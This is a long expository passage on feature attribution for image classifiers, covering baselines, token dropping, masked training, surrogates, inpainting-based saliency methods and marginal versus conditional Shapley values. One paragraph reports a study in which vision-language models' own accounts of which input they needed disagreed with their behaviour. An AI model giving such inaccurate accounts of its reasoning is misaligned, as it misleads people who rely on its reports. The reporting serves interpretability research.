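Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives to a black baseline for integrated gradients: a blurred copy of the photograph, random noise, an image as far as possible from the original, and an average over images from the training set. They ranked the pixels of 1,000 photographs with each baseline, removed the top-ranked pixels, and recorded how far the score for the true class fell. Training images and uniform noise did well. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them.

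The last result suggests that a test may favour the baseline that resembles its own fill. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether noise would do even better if the test replaced pixels with noise, and they don't conclude which baseline is best. Each baseline depends on an assumption about what it means for a pixel to be missing, and the test must too.

### Leaving patches out

With a vision transformer, a region can be removed without choosing a colour to fill it. The model cuts the photograph into patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. Its self-attention layers then update each token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens, and the weights add up to 1. This calculation does not require a fixed number of tokens. If a photograph produces 196 tokens and someone deletes 60 of them, the weights spread over the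 remaining 136, and the deletion introduces no black square or sharp edge.

The method can remove only whole patches. Jain and colleagues drop a token if the mask touches any part of its patch. In the photograph of the woman holding a dog, many patches along her arms would contain both sleeve and fur, so removing her would also remove some of the dog.

Comparing ResNet-50 with black patches to ViT-S with dropped tokens changes both the network and the removal method. Jain and colleagues separate the two in an appendix by painting patches black for ViT-S. With the same black patches, ViT-S already showed much less bias than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens reduced it further. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the transformer itself.

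Convolutional networks need a complete grid, but the layer masking of Balasubramanian and Feizi comes close to leaving a region out. It passes the mask through the network along with the image. Before each filter is applied, the method fills a thin rim of cells just inside the hole with the average of their visible neighbours, so that the filter does not respond to an artificial edge. A cell in the next layer counts as visible if at least one visible cell contributed to it, so the hole shrinks from layer to layer. At the end, the network averages only over visible cells. With half of the 16 × 16 patches removed at random, ResNet-50 kept an accuracy above 70% on ImageNet. Filling the rim still involves a small guess that the area behind the object has the same colour as its surroundings.

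Newer test results conflict on how far transformers solve the problem. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) claims that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias, and illustrates this with masked photographs that vision transformers classify correctly and ResNet-50 does not. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) painted patches of medical images black and found a strong bias in a larger vision transformer, ViT-B16. It correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor", but the label changed to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. A removal method would have counted those areas as evidence for the diagnosis.

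They measure the bias by comparing the share of complete images that receive each class, p_k, with the share of masked images, q_k:

bias = Σ q_k log(q_k / p_k)

The result is zero when masking leaves the share of scans given each label unchanged. If a classifier labels half of the complete scans "tumor" but only a tenth of the masked ones, the result is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Some of such a shift may not be an error, since a classifier has good reason to label a scan "healthy" when the mask covers the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues partly address this by reporting that the shift persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

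Sridhar and colleagues also tried attention masks, which make a transformer ignore chosen patches, much as dropping tokens does. Their own correction often reduced the bias more than these changes to the architecture, so ignoring the patches did not always remove it. The difference from the ImageNet results may come from the medical images or from the network. They say that nobody yet knows how the bias depends on the variety in a dataset and on the architecture.

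### Training on incomplete images

Another remedy is to make masked images ordinary. Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half the patches missing from the training images. ResNet-50 now kept its predictions much longer as patches disappeared, and its own LIME map clearly beat a random one. ViT-S behaved almost as before, which they take as evidence that a transformer does not need the retraining. (ROAR, a test for attribution maps, uses retraining in a similar way.)

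The retraining took about 20 hours on four graphics cards, which is practical for a network of this size. The bigger problem is that retraining produces a different network. Suppose two features of an image carry the same information and the original network uses only one of them. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that a network retrained without that feature can learn to use the other and perform just as well. Because the missing feature is redundant in the data, the new network's scores suggest it was unimportant, even though the original network relied on it.

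A surrogate model stays closer to the original. It is a second network, g, that learns to reproduce the original network's scores from incomplete images. For each training photograph x, one records the score s(x), hides some patches, and adjusts g so that its output for the visible part v comes closer to s(x). Many different photographs could share the same visible part, and g has to give one answer for all of them. The answer with the smallest average squared error is their mean score:

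g(v) = E[s(x) | v]

If 60% of the photographs that fit v score 0.9 and 40% score 0.4, the best output for g is 0.7. This is the average over possible contents that the "unknown" meaning of absence requires, and g estimates it without sampling a fill. The training set rarely contains two photographs with the same visible part, so g has to generalise from similar ones, and its errors are hard to check.

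MCal, the correction that Sridhar and colleagues propose, is close to the smallest possible surrogate. It leaves the original network unchanged and replaces z, the list of raw class scores that the network turns into probabilities, with Wz + b. W and b are fitted so that the result for a masked image predicts the class that the network gave the complete image. For two classes, this takes only six numbers. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal often reduces the bias more than retraining does. But MCal works only on the network's outputs, so if the masked scans of a sick patient and a healthy one produce the same z, no choice of W and b can separate them.

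A vision-language model takes pictures and text and answers in words, so it can be asked whether it needed the picture, without removing anything. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tested ten such models on problems that came both as an image and as equivalent text. On two of the tasks, the models' answers indicated that either version was enough in 92.6% and 88.3% of cases, but their behaviour confirmed this in only 80.9% and 54.6%. Although the experiment removed a whole input rather than part of a picture, it gives little reason to trust a model's own account of which parts it used.

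### A region that is hidden has not been taken away

Token dropping, masked training and surrogates all deal with a region that the classifier cannot use, rather than a scene from which the object has been removed. They can therefore miss the very dependence that one wants to find.

Suppose the "dog" score for the photograph of the woman on the lawn is 0.80 with a person in the picture and 0.60 without one, so her removal effect should be 0.20. A surrogate that receives the photograph with her region hidden still has the dog at chest height and the human shadow on the grass. If 95% of photographs with such a visible part contain a person, the surrogate's best prediction is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.79, and the measured effect is only 0.01. The classifier depends on the person, but the rest of the picture makes a person so likely that hiding her barely changes the prediction. The 0.01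 correctly measures how much her pixels added to what the rest of the picture already showed.

Even this interpretation doesn't apply to a transformer trained only on complete images, because nothing in its training made its output for 136 tokens an average over the possible contents of the other 60. The experiments on ImageNet show that its predictions usually remain sensible, which is useful, but they don't establish what the output means.

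The hole can also provide information, since a mask that follows a person's outline leaves a gap in the shape of a person. Balasubramanian and Feizi write that dropping tokens would make a transformer completely insensitive to the shape of the mask. This seems too strong, because the remaining tokens keep their position codes, so the missing positions can still be recovered. Training on complete images doesn't reward a transformer for using the gaps, but training on masked images may, if the gaps differ between classes.

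Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give a simple case. Suppose that the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and that the mask always covers the object. A classifier retrained on the masked pictures can answer correctly from the position of the hole, although the object is gone. They express the problem in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one thing tells about another. For the class C, the mask M and the filled image x',

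I(x'; C) = I(C; x' | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x')

On the right, I(C; x' | M) is the information the filled image gives about the class once the mask is known, and I(C; M) is the information the mask gives by itself. The subtracted term is what the mask would add for someone who already has x'. If the fill is a reserved colour that occurs nowhere else, the mask can be recovered from the image and adds nothing, so the subtracted term is zero and I(C; M) counts in full. Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that removing random patches during training is not enough to stop a network from relying on the mask's shape. A fill that blends into its surroundings makes the hole harder to find, but it has to be a guess about what those surroundings contain.

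## Inpainting inside saliency methods

A surrogate model estimates the average score over everything a hidden region might contain, without generating any of it. A more direct method generates some possible contents, runs the original classifier on each version, and averages the scores. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) did this for small patches, using a simple statistical model of neighbouring pixels. Later methods replaced that model with an inpainter, which can fill a region of any shape.

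### Averaging over what a patch might have contained

Zintgraf and colleagues built on prediction difference analysis, a method that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published in 2008. It uses the "unknown" meaning of absence. To remove a patch, one works out the probability that the classifier would give a class c if it had only the rest of the image:

p(c | rest) = E[p(c | rest, fill)] = Σ p(fill | rest) · p(c | rest, fill)

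The sum runs over every possible fill for the patch. The first factor, p(fill | rest), is the probability of that fill given the visible pixels. The second is an ordinary classifier score, because filling the patch completes the image.

A colour patch of 10 × 10 pixels has 300 values, so there are too many possible fills to try them all. Zintgraf and colleagues averaged the scores from 10 random fills per patch and saw no significant difference with more. They replaced the 2008 method's marginal fills, which ignore the rest of the image, with conditional fills, which depend on it. To simplify, they assumed that a pixel depends mostly on its near neighbours and that this dependence is the same everywhere in the picture. One model of 14 × 14 patches is then enough for the whole photograph. Their model was a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. Given the 96 pixels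 in the rim of a patch, it generates random values for the 100 pixels inside.

They compare the two probabilities as odds, p/(1 − p), on a logarithmic scale:

weight of evidence = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | rest)

If the complete photograph scores 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) and the average over the fills is 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1), the patch contributed 2 bits of evidence for the class. A negative value means the patch was evidence against the class. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the face supported "cockatoo" while parts of the body counted against it, most likely because they suggested the runner-up class, white wolf.

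The patch slides across the image one pixel at a time, and each pixel gets the average value of all the patches that contained it. A 224 × 224 image has 46,225 patch positions, so ten fills at each position require 462,250 runs of the classifier. One photograph took 20 minutes with AlexNet, a small early network, and 70 minutes with the larger VGG.

Zintgraf and colleagues found that conditional fills gave maps more concentrated on the object than marginal fills, illustrating this with images of an ostrich and a saxophone. In the saxophone image, marginal fills also gave high importance to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. Conditional fills avoid this by construction, because a pixel gets high importance only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its surroundings. Zintgraf and colleagues consider this an improvement, but whether predictable pixels should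 lose importance is disputed.

The small window can also make the map understate the importance of a large object. In the photograph of the woman on the lawn, a patch in the middle of her coat is surrounded by more coat, so every likely fill is coat. The map may then show little importance there even if the "dog" score depends on her, since none of the fills removes her. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, says the approach avoids off-distribution images but requires a model of the conditional probabilities. For a region as large as a person, that model has to represent hedges and lawns as well as neighbouring pixels.

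### FIDO

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used an inpainter as that model. Their method is called FIDO, because it fills in the pixels that it drops out. Like meaningful perturbation, it searches for the region to remove, but it can't use the same kind of mask. A mask value of 0.5 mixes half of a pixel with half of its replacement, whereas an inpainter needs a definite list of missing pixels. FIDO therefore gives each pixel a probability of removal and draws all-or-nothing masks from those probabilities. It works as follows:

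1. Give every pixel i a removal probability θ_i, starting at 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of masks. In each mask, pixel i is missing (m_i = 1) with probability θ_i, independently of the others.
3. For each mask, run the inpainter on the visible pixels to get a fill f, and put it into the gap to make the changed image x'.
4. Run the classifier on x' and convert its probability s into log-odds, ℓ = log(s/(1 − s)).
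5. Add a penalty for the size of the region, and adjust every θ_i to lower the batch's average total.
6. Repeat for 300 batches. The final probabilities are the attribution map.

The total in step 5 is Fong and Vedaldi's deletion or preservation objective, with the log-odds ℓ(x') in place of the score s(x'). Under preservation, the map shows the probability of keeping each pixel. (The size penalties printed in the paper are the wrong way round for its own definition of the mask, but its description in words is clear.)

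Log-odds still change noticeably when the classifier is almost certain. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to the probability but 2.3 to the log-odds. Chang and colleagues set λ, the penalty per pixel, to 0.001, so under preservation, keeping another 1,000 pixels is worthwhile only if it raises the log-odds by more than 1, equivalent to roughly a rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.73.

Step 5 also needs a gradient, and a random draw doesn't have a useful one. If θ_i rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the drawn mask usually stays exactly the same, so the slope is zero. FIDO gets around this with a relaxed Bernoulli variable, also called the Concrete distribution. It draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and sets

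m_i = σ( [log(θ_i/(1 − θ_i)) + log(r/(1 − r))] / t )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and t is a "temperature" of 0.1. With θ_i = 0.5, a draw of r = 0.6 gives a mask value of 0.98 and r = 0.4 gives 0.02. The mask is almost all-or-nothing, but it changes smoothly with θ_i, so the optimiser has a slope to follow. The price is a slightly wrong gradient, because it belongs to the smoothed problem.

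FIDO's inpainter is DeepFill-v1, which Agarwal and Nguyen later used too. It is a GAN with contextual attention, meaning that the network matches a rough first fill against the visible parts of the image and reuses their features. DeepFill-v1 returns one fill per mask, so FIDO averages over many masks but not over different fills for the same mask. This is looser than the formula's average, which covers everything the region might contain.

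Processing one photograph takes about a minute on one graphics card. FIDO still needs some of Fong and Vedaldi's protection against artefacts, so it learns a coarse mask of 56 × 56 cells, enlarges it, and penalises roughness. When Chang and colleagues dropped the roughness penalty and learned the mask at finer resolution, small artefacts appeared outside the objects even with the GAN, though far fewer than with a mean-colour fill.

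They also found more artefacts with the deletion objective than with preservation. They suspect deletion is too easy, because a class's score falls whenever any of the other 999 classes gains, and a few odd pixels can cause that. Raising the score of one particular class is harder. They therefore used preservation for their main results.

### Good crops and bad boxes

Chang and colleagues tested FIDO on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a ResNet classifier. One of their measures was the saliency metric, which Dabkowski and Gal introduced in 2017. It takes the smallest rectangle that contains all the pixels marked as important, crops the photograph to that rectangle, enlarges the crop to full size and classifies it. If the rectangle covers a fraction a of the image and the crop scores p, the metric is

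log max(a, 0.05) − log p

Lower values are better. A crop covering a quarter of the image with a score of 0.8 gets −1.16, while the whole image with the same score gets 0.22. The other measure, localisation error, compares the rectangle with a box a person drew around the object. The rectangle counts as correct if their overlap is more than half of the total area they cover together.

| Map | Saliency metric | Localisation error |
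|---|---|---|
| FIDO, mean colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| FIDO, blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| FIDO, noise | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| FIDO, average of nearby visible pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| FIDO, variational autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| FIDO, contextual-attention GAN | −0.021 | 57.0% |
| Dabkowski and Gal's trained network | 0.076 | 47.8% |
| Centred box, half the image | 0.414 | 46.9% |
| Whole image | 1.029 | 59.7% |

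Of the six fills, the GAN had the best saliency metric but the worst localisation error. It located objects less accurately than a box drawn in the middle of every picture without running the classifier.

Chang and colleagues reply that boxes drawn by people are a poor standard for these maps. FIDO marks few pixels, and some of them lie outside the object. In a photograph of a tench, for example, it marked part of the net around the fish, and the classifier apparently used the net. The reply is partly convincing, because if a bird's head is enough to identify the species, a map that marks only the head is a good one, but the rectangle around the marked area will usually fill less than half of the bird's box and count as an error.

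They are less consistent about this when they measure artefacts. Their measure is the share of the map that lies outside the human-drawn box, and FIDO with the GAN did best on it. A net outside the fish's box would count as an artefact, although it is their example of useful context.

A weakness of the saliency metric is that it rewards a small region with a high score, which is very close to what the preservation objective optimizes, so FIDO should do well on it. Even so, FIDO beat Dabkowski and Gal's network by only 0.097. That network produces a mask in one pass and was trained without generated fills, so a good result on this metric doesn't require an inpainter.

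Within FIDO, though, the fill clearly matters, and a comparison on 1,000 images separates its effect from that of the search. Meaningful perturbation with blur had a saliency metric of 1.097 (lower is better), FIDO with blur had 0.763, and FIDO with the GAN had −0.092. Chang and colleagues also used the GAN with meaningful perturbation's search, applying a cut-off to make its partial mask all-or-nothing. The metric then ranged from 0.535 at the best cut-off to 1.426 at the worst, so the GAN helped much more when the search used all-or-nothing masks from the start.

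They acknowledged that the method can be only as good as the generator's model of what belongs in the gap, and they expected that model to improve as generators improved.

### Sliding patch, LIME and meaningful perturbation with an inpainter

Agarwal and Nguyen tested whether an inpainter would also improve three existing saliency methods. In two of them, they changed only the fill. SP-G is the sliding-patch method with an inpainted fill instead of grey, so the inpainter runs once at each of the 4,356 positions. LIME-G inpaints the hidden superpixels instead of greying them out, then fits the same linear model as LIME.

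In early trials, adding the inpainter to the original version of meaningful perturbation did not make the maps more accurate, because the method's optimisation was unstable and its penalties on size and roughness strongly influenced the mask. Agarwal and Nguyen therefore made a simpler version, MP2. It starts with nothing removed and at each step adds the two cells of a 28 × 28 mask that have the largest gradients, stopping when the score reaches chance level. MP2 drops the size and roughness penalties, the random shifts and the fixed limit of 300 steps. It still fills with blur, which MP2-G replaces with inpainting.

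They ran all the methods on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and harbours, using a ResNet-50 for each dataset. Lower is better for both scores in the table. The baseline is the whole image for localisation and a random map for the deletion metric.

| Method | Localisation error, ImageNet | Deletion metric, ImageNet | Deletion metric, Places365 |
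|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.7% | 0.208 | 0.215 |
| Sliding patch | 41.9% | 0.200 | 0.256 |
| SP-G | 38.95% | 0.177 | 0.194 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 0.136 | 0.192 |
| LIME-G | 26.55% | 0.117 | 0.158 |
| Meaningful perturbation | 29.35% | 0.165 | 0.201 |
| MP2 | 24.4% | 0.153 | 0.198 |
| MP2-G | 24.03% | 0.131 | 0.187 |
| FIDO | 27.9% | 0.164 | 0.199 |

Each method did better on both measures with the inpainter than with its usual fill. The deletion results are more convincing because the deletion test replaces pixels with a constant colour, which gives no obvious advantage to maps made with inpainting. On the saliency metric, SP-G and MP2-G improved, while LIME-G did about as well as LIME.

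Agarwal and Nguyen write that MP2-G outperformed all the other algorithms on the deletion metric, but in their table LIME-G has the lowest value on both datasets. MP2-G does have the lowest localisation error, but the inpainter contributed very little to this. Redesigning the search lowered the error from 29.35% to 24.4%, and inpainting then lowered it to 24.03%, a difference of about 7 photographs in 2,000. The inpainter made a larger difference to localisation for LIME (30 photographs) and for the sliding patch (59).

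These localisation errors can't be compared with those of Chang and colleagues. Even taking the whole image as the box, which involves no attribution method, gives an error of 39.7% in Agarwal and Nguyen's paper and 59.7% in Chang and colleagues'. FIDO's errors are 27.9% and 57.0%, respectively. Part of the gap probably arises because Agarwal and Nguyen used only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, and chose each method's threshold for turning a map into a box on a separate set of images. Chang and colleagues used the whole validation set and a fixed threshold of 0.5 for FIDO.

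### Stability across settings

An explanation is hard to trust if it changes with an arbitrarily chosen setting. Agarwal and Nguyen compared maps of the same photograph made with five sizes for the sliding patch, five random batches of samples for LIME, and three mask sizes for MP2. The table gives the average rank correlation between the maps on ImageNet.

| Method | Usual fill | Inpainted fill |
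|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 0.404 | 0.317 |
| LIME, 50 superpixels | 0.573 | 0.667 |
| LIME, 150 superpixels | 0.155 | 0.379 |
| MP2 | 0.522 | 0.698 |

LIME with many superpixels gained most, which fits the explanation that its grey samples scored near zero and gave LIME little to fit. The sliding patch became less stable on this measure, rank correlation, but Agarwal and Nguyen call the results on par because the correlations vary so much between photographs. It became more stable on two other measures, which compare the maps' visual structure and the directions of their edges.

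The results for LIME also differ between kinds of pictures, which the average doesn't show. For each of the three measures, Agarwal and Nguyen listed the 100 photographs on which LIME-G had the largest advantage. Most of the photographs on all three lists showed scenes, close-ups or tiny objects. When they did the same for photographs on which LIME was more stable, they found mostly birds and medium-sized objects. They think this matches what DeepFill-v1 can and can't fill. Where LIME-G did worse, the score stayed high whichever superpixels it replaced. A linear fit then has as little variation to work with as when every score is near zero, so the map again depends on the random draw.

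### Feathers and beaks in the background

FIDO's preservation objective keeps only the object or part of it, so the inpainter has the unusual task of generating the rest of the photograph. For the deletion objective, the inpainter replaces the object with background, which it infers from the background around the hole.

Agarwal and Nguyen tried both on 50 photographs of birds, using a segmentation network to find the outlines. DeepFill-v1's results looked realistic when it filled the bird's outline, but when it filled everything except the bird, it put feathers and beaks into the background. They point out that it was not trained for this task. Contextual attention may add to the problem, because it reuses features of the visible pixels, which here all belonged to a bird.

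This can distort an explanation as well as spoil the picture. Suppose that FIDO keeps a small patch of feathers and the inpainter fills the rest of the image with more feathers. The "bird" score may stay high, and the small patch will then appear to be sufficient evidence. But the classifier scored an image full of feathers, so the map understates how much evidence the classifier needed. FIDO's maps could be compact partly for this reason, but neither paper measures how much it contributes.

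Agarwal and Nguyen conclude that deletion is the better objective for use with an inpainter, citing MP2-G's advantage over FIDO. That comparison is weak evidence, because the two methods also differ in search, penalties, mask size and stopping rule. Much of the advantage may be unrelated to the objective, since MP2 with plain blur already located objects better than FIDO did (24.4% against 27.9%). A fairer test would run FIDO's search with deletion. Chang and colleagues did this on a few examples and judged the maps worse. The two findings are compatible, since Agarwal and Nguyen's is about the quality of the filled images and Chang and colleagues' is about artefacts in the maps. With deletion, the inpainter has an easier task, but the optimiser has more ways to lower the score without removing the object.

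### LaMa and diffusion fills

The results so far come mostly from ResNet classifiers and inpainters from 2018 or earlier. Agarwal and Nguyen also tried DeepFill-v2, the next version, and saw no significant change. Newer inpainters produce much better pictures, but this has not automatically improved the explanations. Mucsányi and colleagues still consider inpainting the most promising way to define a missing feature.

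In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) created LILI by replacing DeepFill in LIME-G with LaMa, an inpainter that uses Fourier transforms so that each layer can draw on the whole image. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the averages and covariances of a network's internal features across two sets of images and is zero when these statistics match. The distance between 10,000 photographs and their altered copies was 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 for ordinary LIME and 56.5 for DeepFill.

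On this measure, DeepFill's images were less realistic than patches of flat colour. This may be partly because LIME in this test painted each superpixel in its own average colour, which leaves a rough version of the photograph, whereas Agarwal and Nguyen had compared inpainting with uniform grey. The measure also has the drawback that an inpainter can get a low distance by putting the object back, because the comparison set consists of the original photographs.

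LaMa sometimes restores the object that was masked out. Superpixels often leave a thin edge of an object uncovered, and in a picture of three rose hips, those edges were enough for LaMa to rebuild the hips almost perfectly. Lindl and colleagues therefore widened each mask by a few pixels to hide the edges, and LaMa then filled the area with background. In another of their examples, the object stayed visible and the score stayed high until the mask was widened by 8 pixels, when the score fell sharply. A weaker inpainter might have removed the rose hips because it couldn't redraw them, so the deletion objective can become harder to apply as inpainters improve.

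On the saliency metric, LILI did best with a margin of 3 pixels, averaging −1.82, compared with −1.63 for LIME and −1.74 for the best version of LIME-G. Lindl and colleagues take the best threshold for each photograph, so these values are not comparable with FIDO's. The test used only 100 photographs, and scores typically lay more than 0.5 from the median, so the differences are modest. A picture of a band-aid shows the benefit more clearly. LILI ranked the band-aid first, but LIME failed to do so with any of eight flat-colour fills.

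Lindl and colleagues found that inpainting made LIME less stable, the opposite of Agarwal and Nguyen's result. They made ten maps of each photograph and measured how well the rankings of the top ten superpixels agreed, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Ordinary LIME reached 0.889, LILI 0.852 and LIME-G 0.723. They suggest this is because a flat colour is the same in every sample, whereas an inpainted superpixel changes with whatever else is hidden. The widened masks also overlap, which mixes the effects of neighbouring superpixels. The two experiments used different flat fills, numbers of samples and classifiers, so the claim that inpainting makes LIME more stable holds only for some settings.

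Lindl and colleagues decided against a diffusion inpainter because LIME typically needs about 1,000 fills per explanation. With LaMa, an explanation took about 12 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for ordinary LIME. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 figure of 5 days to generate 50,000 images with Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, on one A100 graphics card. That is 8.6 seconds per image, or about 2.4 hours for 1,000 fills. FIDO would take longer, since it needs 300 batches and worked poorly with fewer than four masks in each. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues expect faster models to cut the time by orders of magnitude.

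Their own study avoids most of the computation by making one edit per object instead of a heatmap. They trained a detector to find harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They then used Stable Diffusion to remove the seals from 44 test photographs where the detector had found them, and when they ran it again, it found nothing in 36. Removing one seal sometimes raised the detector's confidence in another. They conclude that the detector relies on the seal's shape instead of the context, but this experiment supports only the claim that context is not enough by itself. The evidence that the detector doesn't rely on the original context comes from a second experiment, in which they pasted the original seals onto 15 kinds of new background. The detector missed them in only 42 of 660 images, or 6.4%.

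Replacing the seals with boats worked less well. Only 20 of the 44 edits contained a plausible boat, and the detector labelled half of those as seals. In the other 24, Stable Diffusion removed the seal without adding a boat, so even a modern inpainter may not produce the requested image.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to test attribution maps and reports further weaknesses. The model fails to capture some of ImageNet's finely divided classes, and it performs poorly when the missing pixels are scattered across the image, as they can be with FIDO. The paper's method prompts the model with the classifier's second-choice class. When more than half of the image was missing, the model often satisfied the prompt by adding another object. Preservation usually leaves far more than half of the image to fill, so a diffusion inpainter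 might not solve the problem of the feathers and beaks.

Other work uses diffusion inpainters to make counterfactuals by editing the image until the classifier's prediction changes. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024), for instance, confines the edits to a chosen region and adapts several existing diffusion inpainters to the task.

Diffusion can produce several different fills for the same gap, which DeepFill-v1 could not do and which the average in Zintgraf and colleagues' formula requires. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues instead fixed the random seed so that others could reproduce their results, which gives a single fill per gap. They list the choice of seed among the settings that affect the outcome. In one of their examples, the detector found no seal after one replacement but reported a seal with a confidence of 0.45 after another that looked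 similar. The study ignored detections below 0.40, so the difference in confidence may have been small, but a reader who saw only one of the two images would have misjudged how firm the result was.

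## Which distribution the fill should be drawn from

A diffusion inpainter can produce many fills for the same gap, so someone has to choose a probability distribution over them, deciding which fills should count and how often each should come up.

A conditional fill is drawn from p(fill | rest), which inpainters are meant to approximate, and a marginal fill is drawn from p(fill), which ignores the visible pixels. The simplest way to get a marginal fill is to paste in the same region from a randomly chosen photograph. A fill can also be drawn from a chosen reference group, such as healthy tissue for a gap in a medical scan. This kind of fill normally still has to match its surroundings, so its distribution is p(fill | rest, group).

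A realistic fill can hide the dependence that the explanation is meant to reveal, so the most realistic fill may not give the best explanation. A small example shows this.

### A sky, a sea and Shapley values

Suppose every photograph in a collection shows a sky above a sea. Both are blue in half of the photographs and red in the other half. A classifier outputs 1 if the sky is blue and 0 if it is red, regardless of the sea's colour. We give it one of the blue photographs, and it outputs 1.

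When a conditional fill replaces the sky, the new sky is always blue, because a blue sea always goes with a blue sky. The score stays at 1, so the removal effect is 0, although the classifier uses only the sky. A marginal fill takes the new sky from a random photograph, so it is blue half the time. The average score is then 0.5, which gives the sky an effect of 0.5. The sea has an effect of 0 because changing it never changes the output. These effects match the classifier's rule, but half of the images with a replaced sky show a red sky over a blue sea, which never occurs in the collection. If the reference group contains only red skies, the score drops to 0 and the sky's effect is 1.

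With conditional fills, removing the sea has no effect either. Neither region gets any credit, yet hiding both lowers the average score to 0.5. Shapley values avoid this problem by removing regions in every combination. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, each gets the rise in earnings when they join, and the result is averaged over all possible orders. For an image, the members are the n regions, and v(S) is the average score when only the regions in S are visible. The Shapley value of region i is

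φ_i = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out region i, |S| is the number of regions in S, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i. For the sky and the sea, v takes these values:

| Visible | v with conditional fills | v with marginal fills |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sky only | 1 | 1 |
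| Sea only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

There are only two orders, sky first or sea first, and each has a weight of one half. With conditional fills,

φ_sky = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

φ_sea = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

Whichever region appears first reveals the colour of the other and gets the whole rise of 0.5, so they share the credit equally. With marginal fills,

φ_sky = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5

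φ_sea = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

Both pairs add up to 0.5, the score of this photograph minus the average score of the collection. The dispute is about how to divide this difference.

### The argument for marginal fills

The example is a version of one in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), which uses two binary features that are always equal and a function that depends only on the first. Janzing and colleagues consider the 0.25 for the second feature a mistake, because the function does not depend on it.

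They trace the mistake to a confusion between observing a value and setting it. Someone who observes a blue sea learns that the sky is blue too. Someone who sets the sea's pixels to blue in a computer learns nothing about the sky. Janzing and colleagues therefore distinguish the features of the real scene from the numbers that go into the algorithm. Weather and light may link the sky to the sea in the world, but a programmer can change either set of numbers and leave the other alone. In Pearl's notation, where do(...) means setting a variable instead of observing it, the average output after setting the visible pixels to v is

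E[output | do(visible = v)] = E[s(v, fill)], with the fill drawn from p(fill)

The right-hand side is the marginal average. We can derive it knowing only that the inputs cause the output, without knowing how the sky and the sea affect each other. A marginal fill also preserves the dependencies among the masked pixels, because it takes the whole sky from one photograph rather than each pixel from a different one.

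The theory behind SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, uses conditional averages, but the software approximated them with marginal averages, which are much easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average is the right quantity, and that attempts to improve on it by estimating the conditional average more accurately are misguided.

They tested this on linear models, which multiply each feature x_j by a weight α_j and add up the results. They took the correct attribution of a feature to be α_j(x_j − E[X_j]), its weight times its difference from its average. On both artificial data and recordings from smartphone motion sensors, marginal fills came closer to these values than conditional ones. But for a linear model, the marginal Shapley value equals this formula apart from sampling error, so the test could hardly have come out differently. Linear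 models also avoid the main difficulty with marginal fills, because they apply the same linear formula outside their data as inside it, whereas a neural network's output there may be almost anything.

### The argument against impossible images

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues object to marginal fills because they can produce images outside the data manifold, the small part of all possible inputs that real data occupy. They show a handwritten digit in which a few pixels stay and the rest come from other random digits. The network has never learned what to do with the resulting jumble of strokes, a problem they describe as garbage in, garbage out.

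Many different models can give the same output for every real input. In the sky and sea collection, a classifier that uses only the sea gives the same answers as one that uses only the sky. Marginal fills give these two classifiers opposite explanations, while conditional fills give both the same explanation, 0.25 for the sky and 0.25 for the sea. Frye and colleagues consider this agreement an advantage, because the two classifiers behave identically on the data.

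Frye and colleagues trained a network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for any change in its output when they switched the person's recorded sex. The new network was as accurate as the old one and made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. But the marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional value stayed about the same. An auditor who looked only at the marginal value might conclude that the network no longer treated men and women differently, although its predictions had hardly changed.

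Janzing and colleagues' argument suggests replying that the marginal value is correct, because the new network does ignore the recorded sex. Its predictions still differ between men and women much as they did before, presumably because it gets the same information from other columns. The auditor's mistake is to assume that a network that ignores this column can't produce that difference.

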